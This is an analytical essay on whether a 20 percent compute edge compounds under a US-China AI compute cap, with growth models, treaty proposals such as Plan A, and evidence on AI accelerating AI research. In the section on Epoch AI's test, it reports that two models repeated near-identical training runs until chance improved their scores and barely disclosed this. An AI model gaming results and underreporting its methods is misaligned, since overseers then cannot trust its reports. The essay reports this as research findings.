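# Whether a small compute advantage compounds under an AI compute cap, and what treaty terms can do about it

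## Compute quotas and the fear that a small edge will grow

In AI policy, compute means the chips and running time used to train, test and operate AI models. Governments can count compute more easily than any other ingredient of AI because few companies design the chips, few factories make them, and most of the chips sit in very large data centres that are hard to hide. Algorithms and expertise leave no comparable physical trace. People who want rival states to slow AI down by agreement therefore often propose a compute cap, which is a limit on the compute that the parties may hold or use.

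Each party's compute allowance under the cap is its quota, and quotas need not be equal. If one state may hold 120 units of compute and its rival 100, the quota ratio is 1.2 and the larger holder has a 20 percent edge. The models that both states may still run can do research, help design chips and take on paid work, so even a small compute edge might put its holder a bit further ahead each year the cap lasts. If that happened, the follower, meaning the state behind in AI capability, would have a reason to refuse the deal, or to leave it later as quotas that seemed tolerable at signing came to look worse. How much a treaty's terms must do about this depends on whether the leader's edge really grows in this way, and how fast.

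### What a cap can limit

A developer uses compute for training, experiments and inference. Training produces a model. Experiments, which researchers run before and alongside training, are mostly smaller trial runs that show which methods work. Inference is running the finished model, and each answer it gives takes more compute.

A cap can limit only the compute used in any single training run, leaving a state free to own as many chips as it likes, or it can limit all AI compute, including the compute that runs finished models. The choice matters a good deal to a state that fears falling behind. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American policy institute, explains why with a comparison to factories. A firm with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products or large volumes. Even American companies put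 only a fraction of their compute into training their best models, so a country with much less total compute can still carry out a competitive training run.

A limit on training runs thus restricts the rivals where they are already closest and leaves the rest of their compute unrestricted. Suppose the leader has 120 units of compute, the follower has 100, and no training run may use more than 10. Both can train an equally large model. If each is doing one such run, the leader has 110 units left for everything else and the follower has 90, a ratio of 1.22. The limit also doesn't stop the leader from buying more chips. If the leader had 900 units and the follower still had 100, they would have 890 and 90 left, a ratio of almost 10 to 1, and both states would still be complying with the limit.

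Some proposals limit research compute and leave deployment uncapped. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, considers "pacing", which means deliberately slowing frontier research, for example by capping what labs spend on research and development while they go on deploying AI. Parrack puts the American advantage in total compute at 9 to 1. If China gave half its compute to research and one American lab matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for deployment against China's 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1, which is nearly double the overall ratio. If three American labs each matched it, the ratio would be 15 to 1. A proportional rule would instead keep the two countries' research compute in the same ratio as their total compute. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, list one such rule, which would require 80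 percent of compute to go to serving customers and 20 percent to research.

Of these designs, only a limit on all AI compute fixes the ratio of the parties' total compute and gives "a 20 percent edge" a definite meaning.

### Why states care about the ratio

An arms agreement that benefits both sides can still fail if one side expects the other to gain more and use that advantage to pressure it later. Scholars of international relations call this the problem of relative gains. American chip policy already reflects this concern. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) recounts how the Biden administration resolved in 2022 to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The paper suggests that Washington aim for total compute of about eight or nine times China's. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants chip exports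 to stop whenever the ratio falls below 10 to 1. These are unilateral targets for export policy that nobody has offered to Beijing as treaty terms, but they show that American policymakers think of compute as a ratio to defend.

### Three channels

A cap prevents the most obvious way for an advantage to grow, which is for the richer side to buy more chips. But an advantage can still grow in areas the cap doesn't count, and the fear is that it will do so in AI research, chip design and economic growth.

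In AI research, more compute means more experiments and more copies of the models that now do much of the work. Their discoveries raise software efficiency, the capability that a unit of compute yields with current algorithms and data. Better models then do better research on the same chips. A lead in compute produces a smaller lead in research speed, because research does not divide neatly among parallel workers. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research roughly 1.9 times as fast.

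A small compute advantage could grow through chip design. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the AI company Anthropic on competition with China, argues that advanced models will shorten semiconductor research and development. How much this helps a state under a cap depends on the unit in which the treaty counts compute.

Economic growth is the broadest of the three. RAND's commentary likens AI systems to virtual employees. The number an economy can run depends directly on its compute, and they can work in drug discovery, logistics or robotics as well as in AI research. A compute cap doesn't limit what those employees produce or what a government does with a larger economy.

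### Who states the fear

RAND writes that the American compute advantage "compounds into a broader economic advantage over time". Anthropic makes a similar claim about research, where "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead". Anthropic also describes two scenarios for 2028. If the US has tightened its export controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing. If it has not, Chinese models are only a few months behind.

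Neither text is about a cap, and both present compounding as a benefit because they favor keeping the United States ahead. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, is asking for the controls that would preserve that lead. Both texts also assume that the advantage is about tenfold and that each side keeps adding chips. Their argument applies under a cap only if compounding is strong enough to widen a small advantage when the stock of compute is fixed.

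For China, the same mechanism is a reason to stay out. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, and conclude that the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. This is a judgement about how a government will bargain, and it will remain untested until someone proposes quotas. A follower might accept a somewhat smaller quota for a few years if its position held steady or improved. But if a small edge compounds, even a ratio of 1.2 would keep the follower permanently in second place, with the gap widening over time.

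A small compute edge might grow through recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, but experts disagree about this mechanism. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the dispute. Anthropic and many advocates of tight controls believe that the United States has a limited window in which to use its compute lead as full self-improvement approaches. Jensen Huang, who ran the chip company Nvidia until November 2026, and others see self-improvement as another step in ordinary AI development. The note leaves open whether full self-improvement would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or play out gradually.

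### The ratio today

Recent estimates put American compute at 6 to 12 times China's. Phillips-Robins and Tan put it at 9 to 12 times in April 2026, and Parrack's figure of 9 times dates from late October. Two weeks later, Dan Wang put it at roughly 7 times in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Rhodium's projections depend on policy. If Washington takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent American compute through American cloud companies, the gap peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to 3 to 5 times by 2030. Strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, along with an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, would double the gap from 6 to 12 times in 2027.

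The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Rhodium compares the stock installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is located. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That ratio of 25 to 1 leaves out every chip that China already has or gets from abroad. The raw data are also poor. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the Trump administration expected Huawei to be able to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000. Negotiators would have to settle a disagreement of that size before they could set a starting point.

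All of these figures are far above a modest edge, so any negotiated ratio is hypothetical for now, and 1.2 is an illustrative number. Moving from 7 to 1 down to 1.2 to 1 would take a drastic step, such as the United States switching off about 83 percent of its AI compute, or China expanding its own nearly sixfold while the American stock stayed the same. A modest edge is still worth studying because it lies between two outcomes that one side or the other would find hard to accept. Full parity would take away the United States' largest asset in AI, while today's ratio would keep China far behind.

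The current American lead also provides a rough check on this fear. American labs have had a compute advantage of at least seven to one, yet Wang estimates that the follower needs only six to nine months to reach the leader's current position. RAND's factory comparison explains part of why the lead is so short, and Anthropic blames smuggled chips, data centres rented abroad and the copying of American models. Whatever the causes, this record gives little direct support to the idea that a 20 percent edge would keep growing. An argument for worry has to assume that AI will do a much larger share of the research than it has so far.

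### Plan A and the state of the talks

The most detailed public proposal for a US-China agreement of this kind is Plan A, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation in the form of a year-by-year story, in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In his summary, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5 percent of the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can audit. From the early 2030s they train stronger models under a shared capability ceiling, which both raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at models on the level of the best human minds, and superintelligence,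 AI far beyond any human, arrives in 2040. In the scenario, it would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. The plan also makes AI research public and confines AI-driven growth to monitored zones.

A shared capability ceiling differs from a quota. Two states with equally capable models can still run different numbers of copies, so the one with more compute would have the larger AI workforce at every step. The ceiling narrows the research channel, since neither side may train past it, but leaves more of the economic channel open. According to Alexander, the plan's makers think China would sign partly because it is currently losing the race, so an enforced tie would be a gain. This fits Goldstein and Salib's view of what Beijing would refuse.

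The US and China are nowhere near agreeing to such terms. At a summit in September 2026 they agreed on a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Euronews' headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), suggests the two remained far apart. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the day after the summit that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent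 says* (2026). A week later neither side had explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The two countries have not agreed on any quotas. An understanding about human control does not require either to give up compute. An earlier example is their 2024 agreement that a human, never an AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, call that step sensible but doubt it can serve as a template for agreements that would constrain China's AI development, which Beijing is far less likely to accept. Washington was still working to widen the ratio. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to Rhodium's analysts, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that closed the loophole through which Chinese developers had been renting American compute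 in data centres overseas.

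## The arithmetic of a fixed quota edge

A simple model can show how far a 20 percent compute edge alone justifies the fear that a small advantage will compound. The figures below are illustrations based on stated assumptions, several of which are probably wrong in ways that evidence can test.

### One path at two speeds

Suppose two states have equally efficient software on the day a cap takes effect. One has a quota of 120 units and the other has 100, and the quotas never change. Each puts the same share of its compute into AI research, and neither learns anything from the other's work. Software efficiency, A, then rises according to

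dA/dt = C^λ · f(A)

where C is the quota and dA/dt is the speed of progress. The exponent λ is the research elasticity, which describes how strongly research speed responds to compute. At λ = 1, doubling the compute doubles the speed. At λ = 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the compute. The term f(A) covers everything that depends on how far software has already come. It may rise with A because better models do better research, or fall because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two AI powers, uses a law of this form with λ at 0.5.

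Set the follower's quota at 1 and the leader's at q. Whenever the follower reaches some level of A, it moves at speed f(A). When the leader was at that same level, it moved at q^λ · f(A). The difficulty of the next step is the same for both, so f(A) cancels and the leader is q^λ times as fast at every point on the path. After T months the leader is therefore where the follower will be after q^λ · T months, and the follower needs another

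(q^λ − 1) · T months

to get there. That is the lead. With q = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, the leader is 1.095 times as fast, and five years produce a lead of 5.7 months. With λ = 1 the lead is twelve months.

The result holds whatever f is, even when AI improves AI in a feedback loop. Suppose three successive improvements take the follower 12, 6 and 3 months, so that research is speeding up sharply. They take the leader about 11, 5.5 and 2.7 months. The follower finishes after 21 months and the leader after 19.2, a lead of 1.8 months. The totals and the lead would be the same if the steps came in the opposite order, with research slowing down. The leader reaches the fast stretch earlier, but the follower speeds up by the same factor when it gets there, so the leader remains 9.5 percent faster throughout.

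*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, reports the same property in a more detailed model, where doubling the initial speed makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast.

Lead in months for a quota ratio of 1.2, with frozen quotas and an equal start:

| Research elasticity (λ) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
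|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 12 | 24 |

The lead in each row grows linearly for as long as the quotas stay frozen. At λ = 0.5 it is always 9.5 percent of the time elapsed, so it does not compound, however strongly AI speeds up its own development. At that rate, the edge would take 63 months to create a six-month lead, which is about the low end of Wang's estimate of the lead American labs already have.

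### What returns to research change

A lead of 5.7 months could be trivial or enormous, depending on how much happens in that time. That depends on f, so the next step is to choose a specific f for the model.

Suppose AI systems do all the research. The amount of research labor is then A · C, the compute multiplied by what each unit of it can do with current software. Growth models of AI research usually add two kinds of diminishing returns. Parallel researchers duplicate one another's work, so labor enters with the exponent λ. Ideas also get harder to find as software improves, at a rate that a second number, β, measures. Together these give

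dA/dt = k · (A · C)^λ · A^(1−β) = C^λ · k · A^(1+λ−β)

where k is a constant that sets the overall pace. This has the form of the first equation, with f(A) = k · A^(1+λ−β), so the result for the lead still applies.

The return to software research, r = λ/β, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, provided effort keeps doubling at a steady rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains why progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. Above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles automated research labor, which is more than enough for the next round of progress. Below 1, each round adds less labor than the next one needs, so growth slows but never stops. With λ = 0.5 and compute fixed, each doubling of software efficiency takes 41 percent longer than the one before if r is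 0.5, 9 percent longer if r is 0.8, the same time if r is 1, and about 6 percent less time if r is 1.2.

The gap, meaning the leader's software efficiency divided by the follower's, behaves differently in each case. Below r = 1, solving the equation shows that A^(β−λ) rises in a straight line, with a slope proportional to C^λ. After long enough the starting values no longer matter, and the leader's A^(β−λ) is q^λ times the follower's. Taking the root gives an eventual gap of

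q^(λ/(β−λ)) = q^(r/(1−r)).

For a quota ratio of 1.2, the limit climbs steeply as r nears 1, from exactly 1.2 at r = 0.5 to about 2.1 at r = 0.8 and 5.2 at r = 0.9. For a given r, the limit does not depend on λ, though the time needed to approach it does.

At r = 1, software efficiency grows exponentially in both states, and the leader's growth rate is 1.095 times the follower's. The ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's equals the follower's total improvement raised to the power 0.095. This ratio grows without limit, but slowly. It is about 1.9 when the follower's software is 1,000 times as efficient as at the start.

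When r is above 1, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite at a finite date, and the leader's date comes before the follower's. The gap between them grows without bound as the leader's date approaches. The table compares the cases at equal stages of the follower's progress, again with q = 1.2 and λ = 0.5.

| Returns to research (r) | Gap at 10-fold follower improvement | At 1,000-fold | At 1,000,000-fold | Eventually |
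|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.21 | 1.54 | 1.83 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.93 | 3.7 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 1.28 | 2.5 | 16 | explodes until it meets a ceiling |

The rows differ little over the first tenfold improvement. They separate only after improvements of a thousandfold or more, so if a treaty ended or changed its terms before then, its parties would never learn which row was right. The leader also has 20 percent more compute to run its software on, so its advantage in total AI labor is 1.2 times the figures shown. At r = 1 and a 1,000-fold improvement, the total advantage is 2.3.

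Software can't become infinitely efficient. Forethought guesses that it could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI has fully automated AI research, with a middle estimate of 11, and calls this a massive remaining uncertainty. Suppose the ceiling is 11 factors of ten, a 100-billion-fold improvement, and r stays at 1.2 throughout. When the leader reaches the ceiling, its software is about 360 times as efficient as the follower's. If the leader took two years to get there, the follower arrives 2.3 months later, closing the gap. In Forethought's own model, returns fall as software approaches the ceiling, which would make the largest gap much smaller.

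Those 2.3 months may be all that matters if a government could use a 360-fold software advantage to do something irreversible. The model doesn't address whether it could. In the model, the largest gaps appear only when r is above 1 and software can still improve a lot, and a 20 percent edge produces them only briefly.

### Why the lead and the gap come apart

The lead and the gap can move in opposite directions, but people who worry about a small compute edge often say the advantage would grow without specifying which they mean. At r = 0.5, the gap settles near 1.2 while the lead keeps growing, because progress slows and the same multiple takes longer and longer to cover. If software approaches its ceiling without quite reaching it, the gap shrinks to almost nothing, but the lead still grows by more than a month each year.

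Leads of the same length can also correspond to different gaps. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of recent algorithmic progress that include 3-fold and 10-fold a year. If the follower's software improves at either rate for five years, the lead is 5.7 months, but the gap is 1.7-fold at the slower rate and 3.0-fold at the faster one.

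In his account of Plan A in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expresses the fear as a gap. If the American and Chinese economies started out the same size, and the American economy grew 150 percent a year and the Chinese 100 percent, the American economy would be 9 times as large after ten years. That is correct, but the lead is only 3.2 years, and the growth rates already contain a large difference in speed. Measured in doublings per year, growth of 150 percent is 1.32 times as fast as growth of 100 percent. In the model here, with λ = 0.5, a quota ratio of about 1.75 would be needed to produce that difference. A ratio of 1.2 over the same ten years, with the follower again doubling annually, gives a gap of 1.9 and a lead of 11.5 months.

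A government that fears a rival will reach some decisive capability first should worry about the lead, which is the time left to respond. One that fears being outnumbered by AI workers, or facing a much larger economy, should worry more about the gap. Gan separates the lead from the gap for a similar reason, and also distinguishes two ways of counting months: how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and how long the follower would need to catch a leader that stopped. After five years of the main example, the first is 5.2 months and the second, which is the lead as defined here, is 5.7 months.

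If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of the United States and the United Kingdom. If American output is eight times British output and both economies grow at the same exponential rate, American output will always be eight times as large. If growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the larger country's lead grows without any further advantage. In the software model this happens when r is above 1, and it would happen even with equal quotas if one state started ahead.

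### Quotas that grow in a fixed ratio

A treaty could let both quotas rise each year at a fixed ratio of 1.2 instead of freezing them, and this changes the lead a great deal.

If compute grows at a steady rate g, the follower will have the leader's present quota in (ln q)/g months. When quotas double every six months, that is

ln 1.2 ÷ (ln 2 ÷ 6) = 1.6 months.

A 20 percent edge is then worth 1.6 months of compute growth, and the lead can't exceed that. It starts at zero and, with λ = 0.5, is 0.8 months after one year, 1.2 after two and 1.5 after five, against 5.7 with frozen quotas. The full expression after T months is

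lead = (1/λg) · ln[q^λ − (q^λ − 1) · e^(−λgT)]

and as T grows, the last term vanishes and λ drops out. A low research elasticity makes the quota edge matter less, but it also makes the follower's compute growth matter less, and the two effects cancel.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses the same equivalence between compute and time to study a laboratory that waits before developing stronger models. Compute in that scenario doubles every six months, roughly as fast as training compute has grown since the early 2010s. A laboratory that starts a year late has four times as much compute as it had a year earlier, so it can reproduce the original path with one eighth of its compute in research instead of one half, staying exactly a year behind throughout. In the paper on pauses, Gan likewise finds that a follower with half the leader's compute and no access to its ideas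 can keep its lag at six months.

The limit depends heavily on how fast the treaty lets quotas rise. For a ratio of 1.2, the limit is 26 percent of the time quotas take to double. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If quotas grew at that rate, the limit would be 1.8 months. If the treaty slowed quotas to one doubling every two years, the limit would be 6.3 months, and the lead after five years would be 3.7 months. If quotas were frozen, they would never double, so there would be no limit.

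This version of the model can be roughly tested, because both countries have been adding compute for years. With Wang's ratio of seven to one and a doubling every six months, the formula predicts an American lead of 17 months. Parrack's ratio of 3.5 between individual labs gives 11 months. Wang estimates the actual lead at six to nine months. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumed a ratio of five, which would give 14 months, but expected a lead of only three to six months. It attributes the difference to each country dividing its chips among many companies and uses, so that national totals overstate what any single project can use. At the time of that estimate, Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. The formula overestimates the lead in every case, but by less when the ratio compares labs instead of countries.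 Part of the remaining error probably comes from diffusion, which the model leaves out.

Growing quotas don't limit the gap. The leader is still q^λ times as fast at each level of software efficiency, so the gaps in the table above hold whether or not the quotas grow. At r = 1, the gap is still 1.9 when the follower has improved 1,000-fold, but both states reach that point sooner. A follower that fears a long lead therefore has good reason to prefer growing quotas, while one that fears a large gap gets no protection from them and may face the gap earlier. Freezing quotas slows everyone's progress, which is presumably why the parties wanted a cap, but it also means the follower takes longer to reach the leader's current level.

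### What could break the result

The assumption that both states start level is the least realistic one, since American labs already lead. An initial lead adds to the one the quotas create. If the follower begins six months behind and the quotas are frozen at 1.2 to 1, it is 11.7 months behind after five years, and about half of that gap existed before the treaty. With equal quotas, the lead would stay at six months if r were 1, shrink if r were below 1, and grow if r were above 1. If the follower received the larger quota instead, it would catch up after about 63 months.

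The model also assumes that both states devote the same share of compute to research. If the leader uses 50 percent and the follower 60, their research compute is equal and the edge disappears. With the shares reversed, the ratio in research compute is 1.44, and the lead after five years doubles to twelve months. At λ = 0.5, a follower can also cancel a 20 percent quota edge if its researchers, data and management make it 9.5 percent more productive with the same compute. Differences of this size between two countries seem quite possible, and nobody could write them into a treaty.

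The elasticity, λ, is uncertain. Forethought uses 0.6 for the effect of adding parallel research effort, and applying that value to the whole quota gives a lead of 6.9 months after five years. But λ could be lower if compute seldom decides which ideas succeed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and counted how many would have fitted under caps of different sizes. Even doubling a cap would have made relatively little difference to the count. This result is about which discoveries a cap permits rather than how quickly a lab makes them, so it doesn't give a value for λ, but it does make the row with λ = 1 look extreme. The elasticity may also change over time if experiments become the main limit on progress, because clever researchers can't replace the compute that experiments need.

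The value of r may not stay constant either. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development more than others, which would produce growth spurts that stall when the other parts become the bottleneck. Some parts also have limited room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can only get twice as good. The result for the lead holds even if r changes, because f can have any shape. But the long-run gaps in the table require r to stay constant over improvements of a thousandfold or a millionfold, which is far outside anything researchers have measured under fixed compute.

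The model also uses a single number for software efficiency, and it treats many weak AI researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would match one exceptional researcher, and separates the share of research tasks AI can do at all from its efficiency at those tasks. In Tadepalli's model, r is the lower of two returns, one for that share and one for that efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may become much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at other work. The two states could then have a large software gap but be nearly level in the abilities that matter to an army or an economy.

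Several assumptions concern the treaty and the world around it:

- Neither side learns from the other. If publication, copying or espionage lets the follower close a fixed share of the gap each month, as in Gan's model of pauses, the lead may level off even with frozen quotas.
- Both quotas count actual computing power, and both sides keep to them. If the treaty counts chips instead, better chip designs raise C for whichever side invents them. A follower that hides another 5 units of compute lowers the real ratio from 1.2 to 1.14.
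- AI does all the research. While human researchers still do part of it, a 20 percent edge in compute is a smaller edge in total research effort.
- Extra income can't buy extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI raises revenue and the revenue pays for more chips. A frozen quota cuts that loop.
- Discoveries arrive smoothly. In practice one unexpected breakthrough could be worth more than 5.7 months, and either side might make it.

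## How much AI speeds up AI research

How much a compute advantage can widen the gap depends largely on r, the return to software research. In the feedback loop behind r, better training methods, better data and more efficient ways of running models help a developer build a more productive AI researcher on the same chips, and that researcher then helps find further improvements.

The speed-up that AI gives research at any one moment is different from r, which determines whether that speed-up grows or fades as software improves. A lab can observe the speed-up, at least roughly, by comparing its current pace with its pace before AI was much use, but researchers have to infer r from past data. The speed-up can be large even if r is below 1, in which case research jumps to a faster pace and then gradually slows.

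### What AI adds to research now

The closest look at a working lab is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's benchmark results, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

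The estimate is uncertain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other labs' models. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

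Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, turned these findings into a single figure for the AI Futures Project. They estimate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This is 80 percent of a doubling, counted multiplicatively (2^0.8, or about 1.74). The figure depends on METR's guess about AI's share, so it is not a second measurement. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4 percent. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors.

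Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concludes that the company's progress already meets this definition. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Evidence from outside the lab is weaker. A review by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy institute, found only limited evidence that partial automation was accelerating AI capabilities in general. On Anthropic's benchmarks, its recent Mythos models follow a steeper trend, but the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up as of August 2026. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers falls between the two.

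IFP's review separates software engineering from research taste, which means judging which experiments are worth running. The evidence on engineering is fairly strong, because the length of the tasks that models can complete has doubled about every seven months. There is less evidence on taste. In one open-ended AI safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23 percent. The result is striking, but it comes from one project and from the company that makes the models.

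Epoch AI has tested whether a model can carry out an entire research project (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a way of improving a model after its main training. Epoch measured their work against a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that invention or had access to the internet.

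Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after the testers allowed for its slower training, or 35 percent on a generous reading. Fable 5's method did not help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol did not mention them, so a human would have had to check everything. Newer models that had probably learned the human method during training still failed to match it, which suggests that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

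The test covered a single invention, and models do better when the target is fixed and easy to measure. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 improved their times mostly by shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas and took the record.

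These findings are consistent if labs now use AI mainly to write code, run experiments and tune known methods, while people choose the directions and check the results. A lab could then progress 1.7 times as fast with models that can't yet do the whole job. But the 1.7 figure is weak evidence about r, because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, which it would not do under a cap.

### Estimating r from past progress

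Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be growing threefold a year, which gives an r of 1. They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would give 2.1 with the same growth in effort. If effort has grown faster than staff numbers because AI now does part of the work, r is lower.

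Forethought starts from data on computer vision and adjusts it step by step to describe a lab in which AI does all the research and compute is fixed.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency in computer vision for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training count too | 4 |
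| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy gains at new hardware scales | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustments nearly cancel, but each is large, and there is little evidence for most of them. In the second step, for example, Forethought doubles the estimate, although small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. The reductions from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 1.7 matter most here because both come from holding compute fixed, as a frozen quota would. Researchers can only estimate these reductions indirectly, because compute was growing quickly in the years the historical data cover.

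Forethought gets its range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, by dividing and multiplying its middle estimate of 1.2 by three. It spreads probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 58 percent probability that r is above 1. Its estimate of about 60 percent that progress will speed up further after full automation therefore restates the same judgement. A middle estimate of 0.9 with the same spread would lead to the opposite conclusion, that progress probably won't speed up further.

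### How many years of progress fit into one

Forethought's simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on compute stays constant, and all further progress comes from software. The simulation draws four numbers at random, many times over:

- The initial speed-up in software progress is between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. Surveys of researchers and a simple economic model mostly gave higher figures, but Forethought chose a cautious one.
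- The returns to software research, r, are between 0.4 and 3.6.
- The distance to the limits of software is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.
- Doubling the number of parallel researchers raises the pace by between 11 and 52 percent, with a median of 23.

In about 60 percent of the runs, at least three years of AI progress fit into one year, and in about 20 percent, at least ten years do. At least three years of progress fit into just four months in 40 percent of the runs, and at least ten years do in 10 percent. Three years of progress is roughly the distance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

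Much of this comes from the initial speed-up rather than from r. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so if software improves eight times as fast, one year brings four years of ordinary progress, even if the pace never rises again. The median case passes the three-year mark with r at exactly 1, so the 60 percent is weak evidence for runaway growth.

The simulation could also overstate the jump, because weaker AI systems may have already made the easy discoveries by the time full automation arrives. Forethought tested a version with gradual automation and reached the same broad conclusion, but it has little confidence in the specific numbers.

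### Two papers that test the loop

Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that AI does all the research. Their model measures the strength of the feedback loop by multiplying three quantities: how strongly software efficiency responds to research effort, how strongly research effort responds to model capability, and how strongly model capability responds to software efficiency. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without further inputs.

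They set the response to research effort at 1, the ratio given above. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate that its response to software efficiency is 6.5. The remaining number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research more than about 15 percent more productive.

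They compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the product. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Over about the same period, Anthropic's engineers went from seeing little measurable benefit from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which makes the product about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, so the true product would be even lower.

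This is the best reason to doubt that the loop could have sustained an acceleration by itself in September. But 9 percent is an average over 16 points, and the most recent points may have had a larger effect than the early ones. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that they did. Cunningham and colleagues also think the response is rising, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

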